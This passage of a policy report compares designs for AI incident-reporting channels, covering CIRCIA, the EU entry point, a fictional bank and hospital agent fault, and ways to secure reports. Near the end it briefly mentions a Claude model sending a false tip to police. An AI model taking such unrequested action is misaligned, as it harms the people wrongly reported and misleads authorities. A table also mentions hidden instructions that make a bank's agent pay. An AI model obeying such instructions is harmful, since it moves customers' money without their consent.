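Companies benefit from having fewer reporting duties, and six people can't represent three industries. GAO also calls the duplication only "potential", because it counted rules that require the same type of report, not how often a company had to file the same facts twice. But the differences in deadlines and definitions are written into law, and nobody seems to dispute them.

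### CIRCIA's long delay

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies that run essential services to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents. A company will have 72 hours to report, counted from when it reasonably believes that an incident has happened. If it pays a ransom, it will have to report the payment within 24 hours. CISA's draft rule covers larger organisations in 16 sectors and some others, such as certain hospitals, regardless of size. One security company executive estimates the total at 316,000 covered organisations (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules*).

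CISA will be able to subpoena companies that don't report. In return, the public can't obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and agencies can't use them as evidence in enforcement actions but can still investigate the incident. This is close to the compromise that would protect a nurse's confidential report but not the hospital's records.

CIRCIA could reduce the number of reports only if other agencies cooperate, because by itself it adds one more. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft rule provides for agreements between CISA and other regulators that would let a company satisfy both through one process. CISA has told banks it will explore this option for them.

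The duties are not yet in force. CISA published its draft in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the final version. It then aimed for May 2026, but a government shutdown forced it to postpone its meetings with industry until June. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so CIRCIA is unlikely to bind any company before January 2027. Until then, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

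Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). However, GAO found that by May 2026 the homeland security department had reported no progress on eight recommendations from 2023, including a standard definition of an incident, that resulted from a council created by CIRCIA. A separate forum for regulators to coordinate their cybersecurity rules had been inactive since late 2024.

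In a small-scale example of combined reporting, electricity companies can use the Energy Department's emergency form for the reports that their industry's own security standard requires. The shared form saves typing, but the two sets of rules have different thresholds, so companies still have to work out separately whether each duty applies. In the standard's first four years, companies filed sixteen reports under it, and none described an attack serious enough to meet its main definition of a reportable incident.

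Regulators should agree on a common form and definitions for AI incidents before each writes its own. Agreeing later means persuading dozens of agencies, some independent of the government, to rewrite rules that already suit them.

### Europe's single entry point

The European Commission proposed a different solution in November 2025. A company would file one report on a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would send the information to the authority responsible under each law. The legal duties to report would remain separate.

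The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not enact this, because the Commission had put the entry point in a separate bill. The proposed website would also take reports required by laws on network security, personal data, banks' digital systems, electronic identity and critical infrastructure, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. If an AI tool leaked a hospital's records and also recommended a dangerous dose, the hospital could report the leak through the website, but the tool's developer would have to report the dose elsewhere.

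### Matching the deadline to the purpose

Healey argues that attempts to merge reporting duties will keep failing until governments work out what they need each report for. A report's purpose should determine its deadline and the questions on the form.

When criminals disrupted Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, officials needed to know immediately whether the public was in danger. Insurers who want to know how often such attacks happen can wait months. Healey and Dab criticise CIRCIA for setting the same 72-hour deadline for urgent information and for information that nobody needs quickly, such as how well a company's security controls worked.

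Applied to AI, this principle might divide one long form into four shorter ones.

| Purpose | What the recipient needs | When | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop harm that is still happening | Product, model version, what it is doing, a phone number | Within hours | Sector regulator, and the security agency if an attack is possible |
| Find the cause | Logs, inputs, recent updates | Within days | Institute |
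| Decide on orders or penalties | Who knew what, and when | Within weeks | Sector regulator |
| Spot trends | Type of failure, severity, volume of use | Every quarter | Whoever combines the counts |

Some differences between duties would remain, and Healey and Dab accept that these differences can be useful. A hospital should report a wrong dose sooner than an online shop reports a wrong delivery address. Requiring the hospital to name the model in three different ways is harder to justify.

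### Who takes charge

When an incident involves several authorities, somebody also has to lead. In November, six months after more than 400 people met to discuss incident management, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. A country that wants a rule for choosing between authorities will probably have to write its own.

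A simple rule could begin with two scores.

| Score | Harm so far | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | One site |
| 1 | A loss that somebody can put right | Several sites in one organisation |
| 2 | Injury or lasting loss | Several organisations in one sector |
| 3 | Death, or loss of an essential service | More than one sector |

A score of 3 in either column would be enough to call the duty officers, even at night. Adding the scores would be a mistake, because a death at one hospital would then count the same as a harmless error in every industry.

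The regulator of the sector with the highest harm score would lead. If two sectors tied, the regulator of the sector that reported first would lead. A security agency would lead while there was evidence of an attacker, and a ministry would lead if no regulator covered the harm. The lead authority would coordinate the response and write the warnings, but the other authorities would keep their own powers.

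### An invented case

The following case is fictional, including its times and numbers. A bank uses an AI agent to prepare payments, and a hospital uses the same agent to suggest doses from patients' charts. On Monday night, the agent's developer updates it from version 3.0 to 3.1. To save space, the new version shortens its notes during a long working day and sometimes omits a cancellation. As a result, it sends payments that bank staff had cancelled and suggests doses that doctors had since reduced.

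Suppose first that the country has a federated design like the Indian one, with the institute searching the regulators' anonymised records.

- **Tuesday, 08:00.** Bank staff discover that the agent has sent eleven cancelled payments. They switch it off and save its logs.
- **09:00.** The bank phones its supervisor and files a one-page report that names the agent and version. It also alerts the security agency, which finds no sign of an attacker. Ten minutes later the supervisor sends a receipt with an incident number.
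- **10:00.** The supervisor already knows which three other banks use the agent, and phones them. One finds a cancelled payment of its own. The supervisor scores the incident 1 for harm and 2 for spread.
- **14:00.** A hospital pharmacist notices that a patient has received twice the intended dose of a blood thinner and has begun to bleed.
- **15:00.** The hospital reports this to the health regulator, which scores it 2 for harm and 0 for spread. It looks like one hospital's mistake, so the regulator asks for details but doesn't warn anybody else.
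- **Midnight.** The institute's nightly search finds that both reports name version 3.1. This raises the spread score to 3 and wakes the duty officers.
- **Wednesday, 01:00.** The health regulator takes the lead because its sector has the higher harm score.
- **01:30.** It sends a provisional warning to every regulator and to the developer. Nobody should rely on version 3.1 without checking the original records, and hospitals should test patients who may have received too much of a drug.
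- **04:30.** The developer moves all its customers back to version 3.0.
- **11:00.** The institute receives the bank's logs. The anonymised record said what had gone wrong but not how long the agent had been running, and the supervisor's lawyers needed the morning to confirm that they could share more.
- **19:00.** The institute reproduces the fault.

The testers had started with short sessions, in which the agent made no mistakes. When they replayed the bank's whole working day, it sent a cancelled payment in 6 of 120 runs. They then invented a patient whose doctor had reduced a dose and put the patient's chart into an equally long session, where the agent suggested the old dose. This confirmed that one fault could explain both incidents, and no real patient's data had to leave the hospital.

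On Friday the developer releases version 3.2, and the institute replays the same day 300 times without a failure. If the new version still failed in 1% of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a failure rate that high is unlikely. But a rate of 0.3% is still quite possible, and would cause three failures a day across hospitals that together ran 1,000 long sessions daily. The health regulator therefore tells pharmacists to keep checking every dose until the institute has completed 3,000 runs without a failure, enough to make even a 0.1% rate unlikely.

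Thirty days after the first report, the health regulator sends a closing report to the bank, the hospital, the developer and the other authorities. The closing report gives the cause, the number of people affected and the changes the developer made.

### The same case with a central body

Now suppose that the bank and the hospital must both report to a central body, which forwards reports to the regulators.

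The bank sends its report and logs at 09:00 on Tuesday. An analyst who doesn't know how unusual the payments are asks the bank some questions, then forwards the report to the bank's supervisor at noon. The supervisor phones the other banks at 13:00, three hours later than in the federated version. By then the agent at one of them has sent two more cancelled payments.

The hospital's report arrives at 15:00, and the central body's software matches it with the bank's within five minutes. An analyst calls both regulators at 15:30. At 16:30 the institute receives the bank's logs, which the central body has had since the morning and is legally allowed to share.

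However, the analyst isn't a pharmacist. The hospital described the patient as "stable", so the analyst scores the harm as 1, the same as at the bank. Because the bank reported first, its supervisor takes the lead. The warning at 16:30 tells everybody to check the agent's work, but leaves out the tests for patients who have already received a wrong dose. A pharmacist at the health regulator notices the mistake and raises the score to 2. The health regulator takes over at 18:00 and sends a corrected warning half an hour later.

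| Step | Federated design | Central design |
|---|---|---|
| Bank supervisor hears | Tuesday 09:00 | Tuesday 12:00 |
| Health regulator hears | Tuesday 15:00 | Tuesday 15:30 |
| Somebody connects the reports | Midnight | Tuesday 15:05 |
| Provisional warning | Wednesday 01:30 | Tuesday 16:30, corrected at 18:30 |
| Developer restores version 3.0 | Wednesday 04:30 | Tuesday 19:30 |
| Institute receives the logs | Wednesday 11:00 | Tuesday 16:30 |
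| Institute reproduces the fault | Wednesday 19:00 | Wednesday 00:30 |

The central design gets the first warning out nine hours sooner. If 40 hospitals use the agent and each gets one wrong suggestion every 12 hours, the earlier warning prevents about 30 wrong suggestions, though pharmacists would probably have caught most of them.

Its disadvantages are the three lost hours at the banks and the incomplete advice to hospitals. Healey and Dab expect the same weakness at CISA, which will have far fewer people who understand banking than the financial regulators. Those regulators also hold private information about banks that they usually can't share with the rest of the government, so a central body might not know which other banks to phone.

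Most of these delays have little to do with who owns the database. A federated system could search for matches whenever a report arrived, instead of once a night, and its members could settle the legal questions about logs in advance. A central body could copy every report to the sector regulator immediately and let the regulator score the harm. With these changes, either design would deliver the report to the regulator at once and compare it with all other reports within minutes.

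Healey and Dab suggest a similar clearinghouse for cyber incidents, which would receive all reports and forward the details to the agencies that need them. For AI, this seems better than either choosing a single authority or leaving each firm to handle several reporting duties on its own. One body needs to see enough of every report to recognise a shared fault, but it doesn't have to decide what a bank or hospital should do.

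### What either design needs

The case went fairly smoothly because the country had prepared for it. Either design would depend on the same six preparations.

- **A shared incident number.** The bank, its supervisor and the developer might each file a report about the same payments. If all three carry one number, nobody will count them as three incidents. When two incidents turn out to have one cause, as here, a common case number should link them.
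- **Model identification.** Both forms must give the underlying model and version, not just the product's name, and the date of the last update. CISA's new form uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques partly so that analysts can connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. Industry groups have also produced a model report for governments to adopt, in IST's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework*. An AI version would need agreed names for models as well.
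- **Named duty officers.** Each authority needs somebody who will answer the phone at half past midnight and has permission to share a file without waking a lawyer.
- **A rule for choosing the lead authority.** The authorities have to agree on it beforehand, and it must allow the lead to change. In the central version, the bank supervisor would otherwise have stayed in charge of a problem that was mainly about patients.
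- **Feedback to the person who reported.** The pharmacist should get a receipt on Tuesday, the warning as soon as it goes out, and the closing report a month later. People who never hear what happened to a report have less reason to send another.
- **Joint exercises.** The authorities should rehearse a case like this one, preferably at night and without telling staff that the two reports are connected.

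A useful exercise would also include a mistake, such as the hospital writing "version 3.0" on its form because nobody there had noticed Monday's update. An exact search would miss the match in either design, and the authorities would learn whether anyone looks for near matches or asks the hospital when the agent last changed.

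## Protecting the channel from leaks, intrusion and false reports

The search that linked the bank's cancelled payments to the hospital's wrong doses required access to both sets of reports. An intruder with the same access could learn which version of the agent was failing, which banks and hospitals used it, and how to make it fail again. Supporters of a central body think earlier warnings justify this risk. Supporters of sector regulators would rather not keep every industry's most damaging reports in one place, and supporters of security agencies would give the collection to whoever can protect it best.

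The EU's Cyber Resilience Act prompted the same argument about ordinary software. It makes manufacturers report weaknesses in their products that attackers are already exploiting. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), written while the law was still a draft, a group of cybersecurity experts objected that dozens of government agencies would share a real-time database of unfixed flaws. They warned that thieves would want the database, that intelligence services might use it for spying, and that a skilled person could work out a flaw just from knowing it existed. They wanted manufacturers to report a flaw only once a fix was public.

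The EU kept the early deadline. Its reporting platform opened in September 2026, and manufacturers have 24 hours to report (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

### What an attacker could gain

A channel for AI incidents would hold several kinds of secret, which would attract different people.

| What the channel holds | Who might want it | What they could do with it |
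|---|---|---|
| Unpatched weaknesses, such as a hidden instruction that makes a bank's agent pay | Criminals, foreign states | Repeat the attack at every bank that uses the agent |
| Dangerous capabilities found in tests | Foreign states, criminals | Learn which model is worth stealing or tricking |
| Trade secrets in logs and developers' notes | Rival developers, foreign states | Copy a training method |
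| Reporters' names | Employers, people accused in a report | Dismiss, sue or threaten the reporter |

Some of these people would not have to break in. An official, or a contractor who maintains the database, may already have a password.

AI can also help an attacker. The NIST slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) distinguish AI that deceives people, for example with better fake emails, from AI that runs a whole attack by itself. An agent could also enter the channel without anyone wanting it to, as agents entered other organisations' systems in 2026.

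### Three break-ins

American chemical plants used to tell CISA which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. Between 23 and 26 January 2024 an intruder got into the system that stored this information. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for running commands remotely, on a device made by Ivanti. The information at risk included the quantities of chemicals, the plants' own assessments of their vulnerabilities, their security plans, and personal details of people the government had checked for links to terrorism. CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any of it.

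The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American banks, had a worse experience with email. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said an intruder had read staff emails and attachments, including supervisory information that banks had supplied. Microsoft noticed the unusual activity on 11 February 2025 and warned the agency. By then hackers had been spying on more than 100 accounts for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). JPMorgan and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically, so the breach also reduced the information the supervisor received afterwards.

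The third case involved a supplier, P3 Global Intel, which runs tip lines for police forces, schools and Crime Stoppers programmes and promised clients that tipsters would stay anonymous "at all times". Hackers stole its data and released it in early 2026. Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack* found personal information about tipsters throughout the leak. US senators Hassan and Banks (2026) wrote to the company's owners that students might stop reporting threats if nobody could guarantee their anonymity.

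### From the sender to the archive

A channel first has to establish who is sending a report. CISA's incident form lets organisations report without signing in, or sign in with a work email address to save a draft and follow up (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The EU platform requires an account, and a national cyber emergency team then checks that the person represents the manufacturer. This check runs alongside the report, so it doesn't delay an urgent warning (ENISA, *Frequently Asked Questions*). An AI channel could check people reporting for hospitals and developers in the same way.

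The institute and the regulators will write to each other often, so they can also sign their messages digitally. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the recipient's software checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the message, even by one digit in a model's version number. A valid signature shows who sent a report, but not whether the report is true.

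Encryption in transit stops anyone who taps the connection from reading the report, and encryption in storage protects it on the disk. CISA had encrypted everything in the chemical system with AES-256, a standard cipher with too many possible keys to try them all, and the intruder had no access to the keys. The OCC's intruder used an account that had permission to open other people's mail. Ordinary storage encryption can't stop that, because an email system decrypts messages for any account with permission.

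A sender could instead encrypt the logs so that only the two or three people working on the case can open them, on their own devices. But the institute's software couldn't then search those logs for a shared fault, and no one could open them if the keys were lost. The model's name and version should therefore stay in a part of the report that the software can read.

Access should depend on a person's role, as Raju and Ravindran propose for India's database. An analyst who counts failures needs the model, version and severity, while an investigator needs the logs, but only for one case. The service accounts that software uses for routine jobs need limits too, because the OCC's intruder used one with administrator privileges. No single account should be able to open every file. If analysts usually open 20 files a day, the system could require a colleague's approval at 60. An intruder could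 still take 50 a day, but would need longer and leave more traces.

Those traces are in the access log, so an intruder will want to erase them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous entry. The fingerprint is a short code that changes completely if anybody alters one letter of that entry. Suppose entry 57 records that a contractor copied a developer's notes. If the contractor deletes entry 57, the fingerprint in entry 58 no longer matches the entry before it. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the institute should send two regulators the latest fingerprint each evening for safekeeping.

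NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to protect the secrecy and accuracy of incident records, which can describe weaknesses that attackers have exploited. Staff also need to review the access log, or an intruder may go unnoticed for a year, as happened at the OCC.

Reporters' names should be stored in a separate system from their reports, linked only by a random case number. CISA separates malicious files from incident reports similarly. The reporter submits the incident report first, then uploads the file through another form and quotes the incident number. A thief who stole only the reports would not have the names, unless reporters had included identifying details. For example, an employer could identify a nurse who wrote that she was the only nurse on the ward that night.

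Technical records can also identify her. SC Media's *Massive Crime Stoppers informant breach compromises over 8.3M records* reports that the stolen P3 data included a page where clients could ask for a tipster's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. A channel that promises anonymity shouldn't record IP addresses.

Collecting less personal data can make it harder to help people after a breach. CISA held the names and birth dates of people it had checked for links to terrorism, but it had no authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask the chemical plants to warn them. An AI reporting channel could give each anonymous reporter a random passphrase for an online mailbox, where the institute could leave questions and any breach warnings.

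Deleting old reports limits what a thief can take. The P3 records reportedly went back to 1987, and CISA offered identity protection to people whose details it had received as early as December 2015. A channel that receives 1,000 reports a month will hold 120,000 if it keeps them for ten years, but only 12,000 if it keeps them for one. If the institute needs logs for later tests, it could delete the reporter's name a month after closing the case and move a cleaned copy of the logs to a computer with no network connection.

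Finally, the channel needs a fallback for when an attacker may be reading the main route. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024) recommends a separate path that does not depend on the compromised network, such as an encrypted phone line or a satellite link. The EU platform's fallback is email, but according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the authorities accept emailed reports only when ENISA has officially declared the platform offline. That rule would not cover the most dangerous case, in which the platform is compromised but still online.

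After the OCC breach, advisers suggested that banks could use paper or flash drives, though S&P Global reported that they considered both less efficient than email. A courier is a reasonable way to send logs that aren't needed until the next day. For urgent warnings at night, duty officers need a second phone network and a printed list of each other's numbers.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

The recipient of a report also has to know who else may see it. Cyber emergency teams usually mark this with the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by FIRST, an international association of such teams. The protocol defines four labels, one of which has a stricter version.

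| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients | The exact wording of an attack that still works |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | A hospital's logs, for the health regulator's investigators |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | A warning for the banks that use a faulty model |
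| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of a new type of fault, for all regulators |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anybody | Published safety advice |

A TLP label can't stop an official from carelessly forwarding a TLP:RED email, or an intruder from reading it. FIRST's TLP standard doesn't cover encryption, isn't a formal classification system and isn't meant to affect freedom-of-information laws. Under the standard, senders are responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the labels and can follow them.

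Even careful recipients may disagree about what a label allows. Under TLP:AMBER, "clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organisation, and for teams with national responsibility the word also covers "stakeholders and constituents". A banking supervisor might reasonably wonder whether the banks it supervises count as clients. FIRST lets the sender add restrictions, so the institute could avoid the problem by writing "banks using version 3.1 may see this" beside the label.

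EU law recognises that labels sometimes aren't enough. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), the national team that first receives a report about a software weakness can delay passing it to other countries' teams if the danger of sharing outweighs the benefit and a label can't reduce it sufficiently. One of four further conditions must also hold:

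- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or other protection within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough detail for somebody to build an attack from it.
- The team can share part of the report, and that part is enough for the others to protect themselves.
- The team is acting as go-between for a researcher and a manufacturer who have not yet agreed to disclose the weakness.

The team may also withhold a report from a recipient that has had a security breach or can't keep information confidential. It may stop using the platform to pass reports on if ENISA announces that the platform itself is affected by a breach.

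For AI, partial sharing is probably the most useful of these options. A developer may need weeks to retrain a model, but hospitals can protect patients as soon as they know which version to distrust, even without the prompt that makes it fail. The rule about weak recipients is harder to apply inside one country, because the institute would have to tell another public authority that it didn't trust that authority's computers.

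### How totals expose a bank

De-identification removes the details that show who sent a report or whom it concerns. It can fail even if the database never displays a single report.

Suppose the database returns only totals. An outsider asks how many incidents all banks reported this month, and the answer is 12. The outsider then asks for the total without Northbank, an invented bank, and the answer is 11, so Northbank must have reported one incident.

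Refusing any question whose answer is below five would not prevent this, because both answers here are well above five. The database could instead compare each question with earlier ones and refuse the second. It would have to keep a record of everyone's questions, because two outsiders could ask one each and share the answers. After a few months, it would be refusing questions from honest researchers because of what strangers had already asked.

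Rounding to the nearest five makes both answers 10, which hides the incident this time. If the totals had been 13 and 12, the database would have returned 15 and 10, and the outsider would know that Northbank had at least one incident. Publishing only fixed tables, such as one total per sector every quarter, is safer because outsiders can't choose what to subtract. But then nobody can ask about a fault that the tables' designers did not foresee.

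The database could also add random noise to each answer. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise to add. A system meets it if adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the operator chooses. For a count, the operator can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

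With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the standard deviation is nearly three incidents. If an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that Northbank had had an incident, seeing one noisy total could raise that estimate to at most about 15%. But the average of 100 separately noised answers to the same question would typically be within about 0.3 of the truth, so the operator has to limit the number of questions or always repeat the first answer. This amount of noise also protects only one incident, and hiding all five at a bank that had five would take five times as much.

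NIST describes differential privacy as relatively mature and notes that the US Census Bureau has used it, but says a lack of standards can make it harder to adopt. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations judge what software sellers promise.

Noise would make shared faults much harder to detect. In the earlier example of hospitals, banks and energy companies, luck alone pushed the combined count to nine only about once in twenty-two years. With this much noise added, the count would appear to reach nine in an ordinary month about once every two years. Raising the alarm level to 14 would make false alarms rare again, but a fault that tripled the failure rate would then set off the alarm in only about 11% of months, compared with 54% for the exact count. The institute's analysts therefore need exact totals,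 and the noise should go into the data outsiders can query.

### Adding numbers without showing them

Regulators can also calculate an exact total without showing each other, or the institute, their own counts. The method is called secure addition.

Suppose the banking supervisor has recorded 4 incidents, the health regulator 2 and the energy regulator 3. They work modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum, so 204 becomes 4. Each regulator splits its count into three shares. It chooses two at random from 0 to 99, then picks the third so that all three add up to its count modulo 100. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two regulators.

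| Who made the shares | Share held by banking | Share held by health | Share held by energy | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (4 incidents) | 37 | 81 | 86 | 204, or 4 |
| Health (2 incidents) | 55 | 12 | 35 | 102, or 2 |
| Energy (3 incidents) | 68 | 90 | 45 | 203, or 3 |
| Subtotal, modulo 100 | 60 | 83 | 66 | 209, or 9 |

Each regulator then adds the three shares it holds and announces the subtotal. The banking supervisor, for example, adds 37, 55 and 68 to get 160, and announces 60. The three subtotals add up to 209, so the total is 9.

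The health regulator has seen only one of the banking supervisor's shares, 81, which would have been just as likely if the supervisor had recorded 40 incidents. Once the total is known, the health regulator can subtract its own 2 and learn that the other two regulators have 7 in total, but not how many each has. Two regulators who worked together could subtract both their counts and learn the third's, so the method hides nothing when only two take part. The regulators also need encrypted links, because somebody who read every message could work out each count.

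The true total must stay below 100, because 109 incidents would also appear as 9. A larger modulus fixes this, but other limits are harder to overcome.

Secure addition can't detect a false input. If the energy regulator typed 30 by mistake, the total would be 36, and the calculation wouldn't show whose entry was wrong. Secure addition also doesn't prevent the subtraction that exposed Northbank. If the banking supervisor missed the next round and the total fell from 9 to 5, everyone could guess that it had previously entered 4.

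A total also can't show what caused the failures. Nine failures might come from one model or from nine. The regulators could run a separate sum for each version and type of failure, and a computer could finish the 200 sums needed for 20 versions and 10 types almost at once. But those sums would miss any new type of failure. Investigating the agent that forgot cancellations would still require the bank's logs, so secure addition is best for deciding when to ask for them.

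### False and machine-written reports

A forger could send false reports to damage a rival's product or to keep analysts busy during a real attack. In an ordinary month with three failures, six convincing fakes would raise the count to the alarm level of nine. A language model could write thousands of them in an afternoon, each naming a different hospital and written in a different style. Some false reports may have no human forger, like the tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police.

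NIST recommends a quick review of each report, first to confirm that an incident has happened and then to judge how serious and urgent it is. It also advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, which would let a flood of false reports delay the response to a real emergency.

The institute can often test a report without knowing who sent it, which is an advantage over a police tip line. If an anonymous message claims that version 3.1 omits cancellations during a long working day, the testers can run that version through one. But testing can't show whether an engineer skipped a safety test. A regulator would have to ask the company for its records to find that out, preferably as part of a wider request so that the company can't guess why.

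A callback by a human analyst is a good way to check a report from a named organisation. If the report comes from a hospital, the analyst should phone the switchboard on a number from the regulator's own records, because a forger would put an accomplice's number on the form. The hospital also has to be sure that the analyst is real, and it can check by hanging up and calling the institute's published number. After the chemical system's breach, WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* (2024) reminded American water utilities that phone scammers had been impersonating CISA staff. At fifteen minutes each, 200 callbacks a day would take 50 hours of staff time, so a busy channel would have to limit them to reports that could trigger a warning.

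Rate limits are cheaper but can shut out honest people. All the computers in a hospital may share one internet address. If the channel accepts five reports a day from each address, the sixth nurse to report the same fault gets an error message, just when the institute most needs to hear from her. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would stop more fakes, but it would also deter nurses who fear losing their jobs.

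As a compromise, the body that licenses nurses could give each of them three anonymous digital tokens a year. It would use a technique called a blind signature, which lets it approve a token without seeing the token's number. The channel could then confirm that a report came with an unused token issued to a licensed nurse, but neither the channel nor the licensing body could tell which nurse. This would limit forgers to the tokens they could steal or buy. Patients and their families have no licensing body, so the channel would still need an open form for them.

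Reports from the open form should be counted separately until somebody has confirmed them, so that fake reports can't set off the alarm by themselves. But if a report says that people may be about to die, somebody should phone the hospital even if the report is probably false.

### One database, several, or divided records

Suppose ten regulators each hold a tenth of a country's reports, and every database, whatever its size, has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. With one central database, a break-in would expose every report about once in twenty years. With ten databases, at least one break-in would happen in about 40% of years, but each break-in would expose only a tenth of the reports. The average loss is 5% of the reports a year in both cases.

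Federated storage is safer if one huge loss does more damage than ten small ones. That is probably true here, because a complete collection shows which weaknesses many industries share. But small regulators may not be able to afford good security. If five of the ten had a 15% chance of a break-in, the average loss would double to 10%.

Split storage divides each report between two bodies instead of dividing whole reports among sectors. One body keeps the names and the other keeps the contents. If each body had a 5% chance of a break-in each year and the break-ins were independent, both would have one in the same year about once in 400 years. The break-ins would not be independent if both bodies used the same email supplier or the same type of remote-access device.

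| Threat | Central database | Federated databases | Split storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | One break-in can expose everything | More places to attack, with less in each | A thief usually needs two break-ins to match names with reports |
| Dishonest employee | Could browse every sector unless roles prevent it | Usually sees one sector | Sees names or contents |
| False reports | One team can compare them all | A forger can send the same fake to several regulators | Callbacks need both bodies |
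| Outage | Every sector needs the fallback | Other sectors carry on | Analysts can read reports but not contact the senders |

A federated system loses much of its advantage if one search program can read every database, because an intruder would then attack that program. The program should run only queries on an approved list, and none of them should return a whole file.

Pooling is also useful without most of the dangerous details. A central index needs the model, version, date, type of failure and severity to connect the bank's payments with the hospital's doses, but not the prompt that causes the failure, the developer's notes or the pharmacist's name. Sector regulators could keep the full files, a separate body could hold the names of confidential reporters, and the institute could receive logs only for the cases it was investigating. The experts who opposed the EU's database would still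 have a valid concern, because a thief could use even an index to find out which version to examine. Access to recent entries should therefore be restricted until the developer has fixed the fault.

Confidential computing might protect the index further. It uses special hardware to process data in a sealed area that even the computer's administrator can't read. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked trusted systems for sharing incident information second in importance for AI security and confidential computing fourth. It recommends the hardware for protecting model weights, code and data, but a country could also use it to compare incident reports. A bribed administrator could then no longer copy the index, but anyone allowed to query it could still learn about a single report by subtracting one count from another,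 such as 11 from 12.
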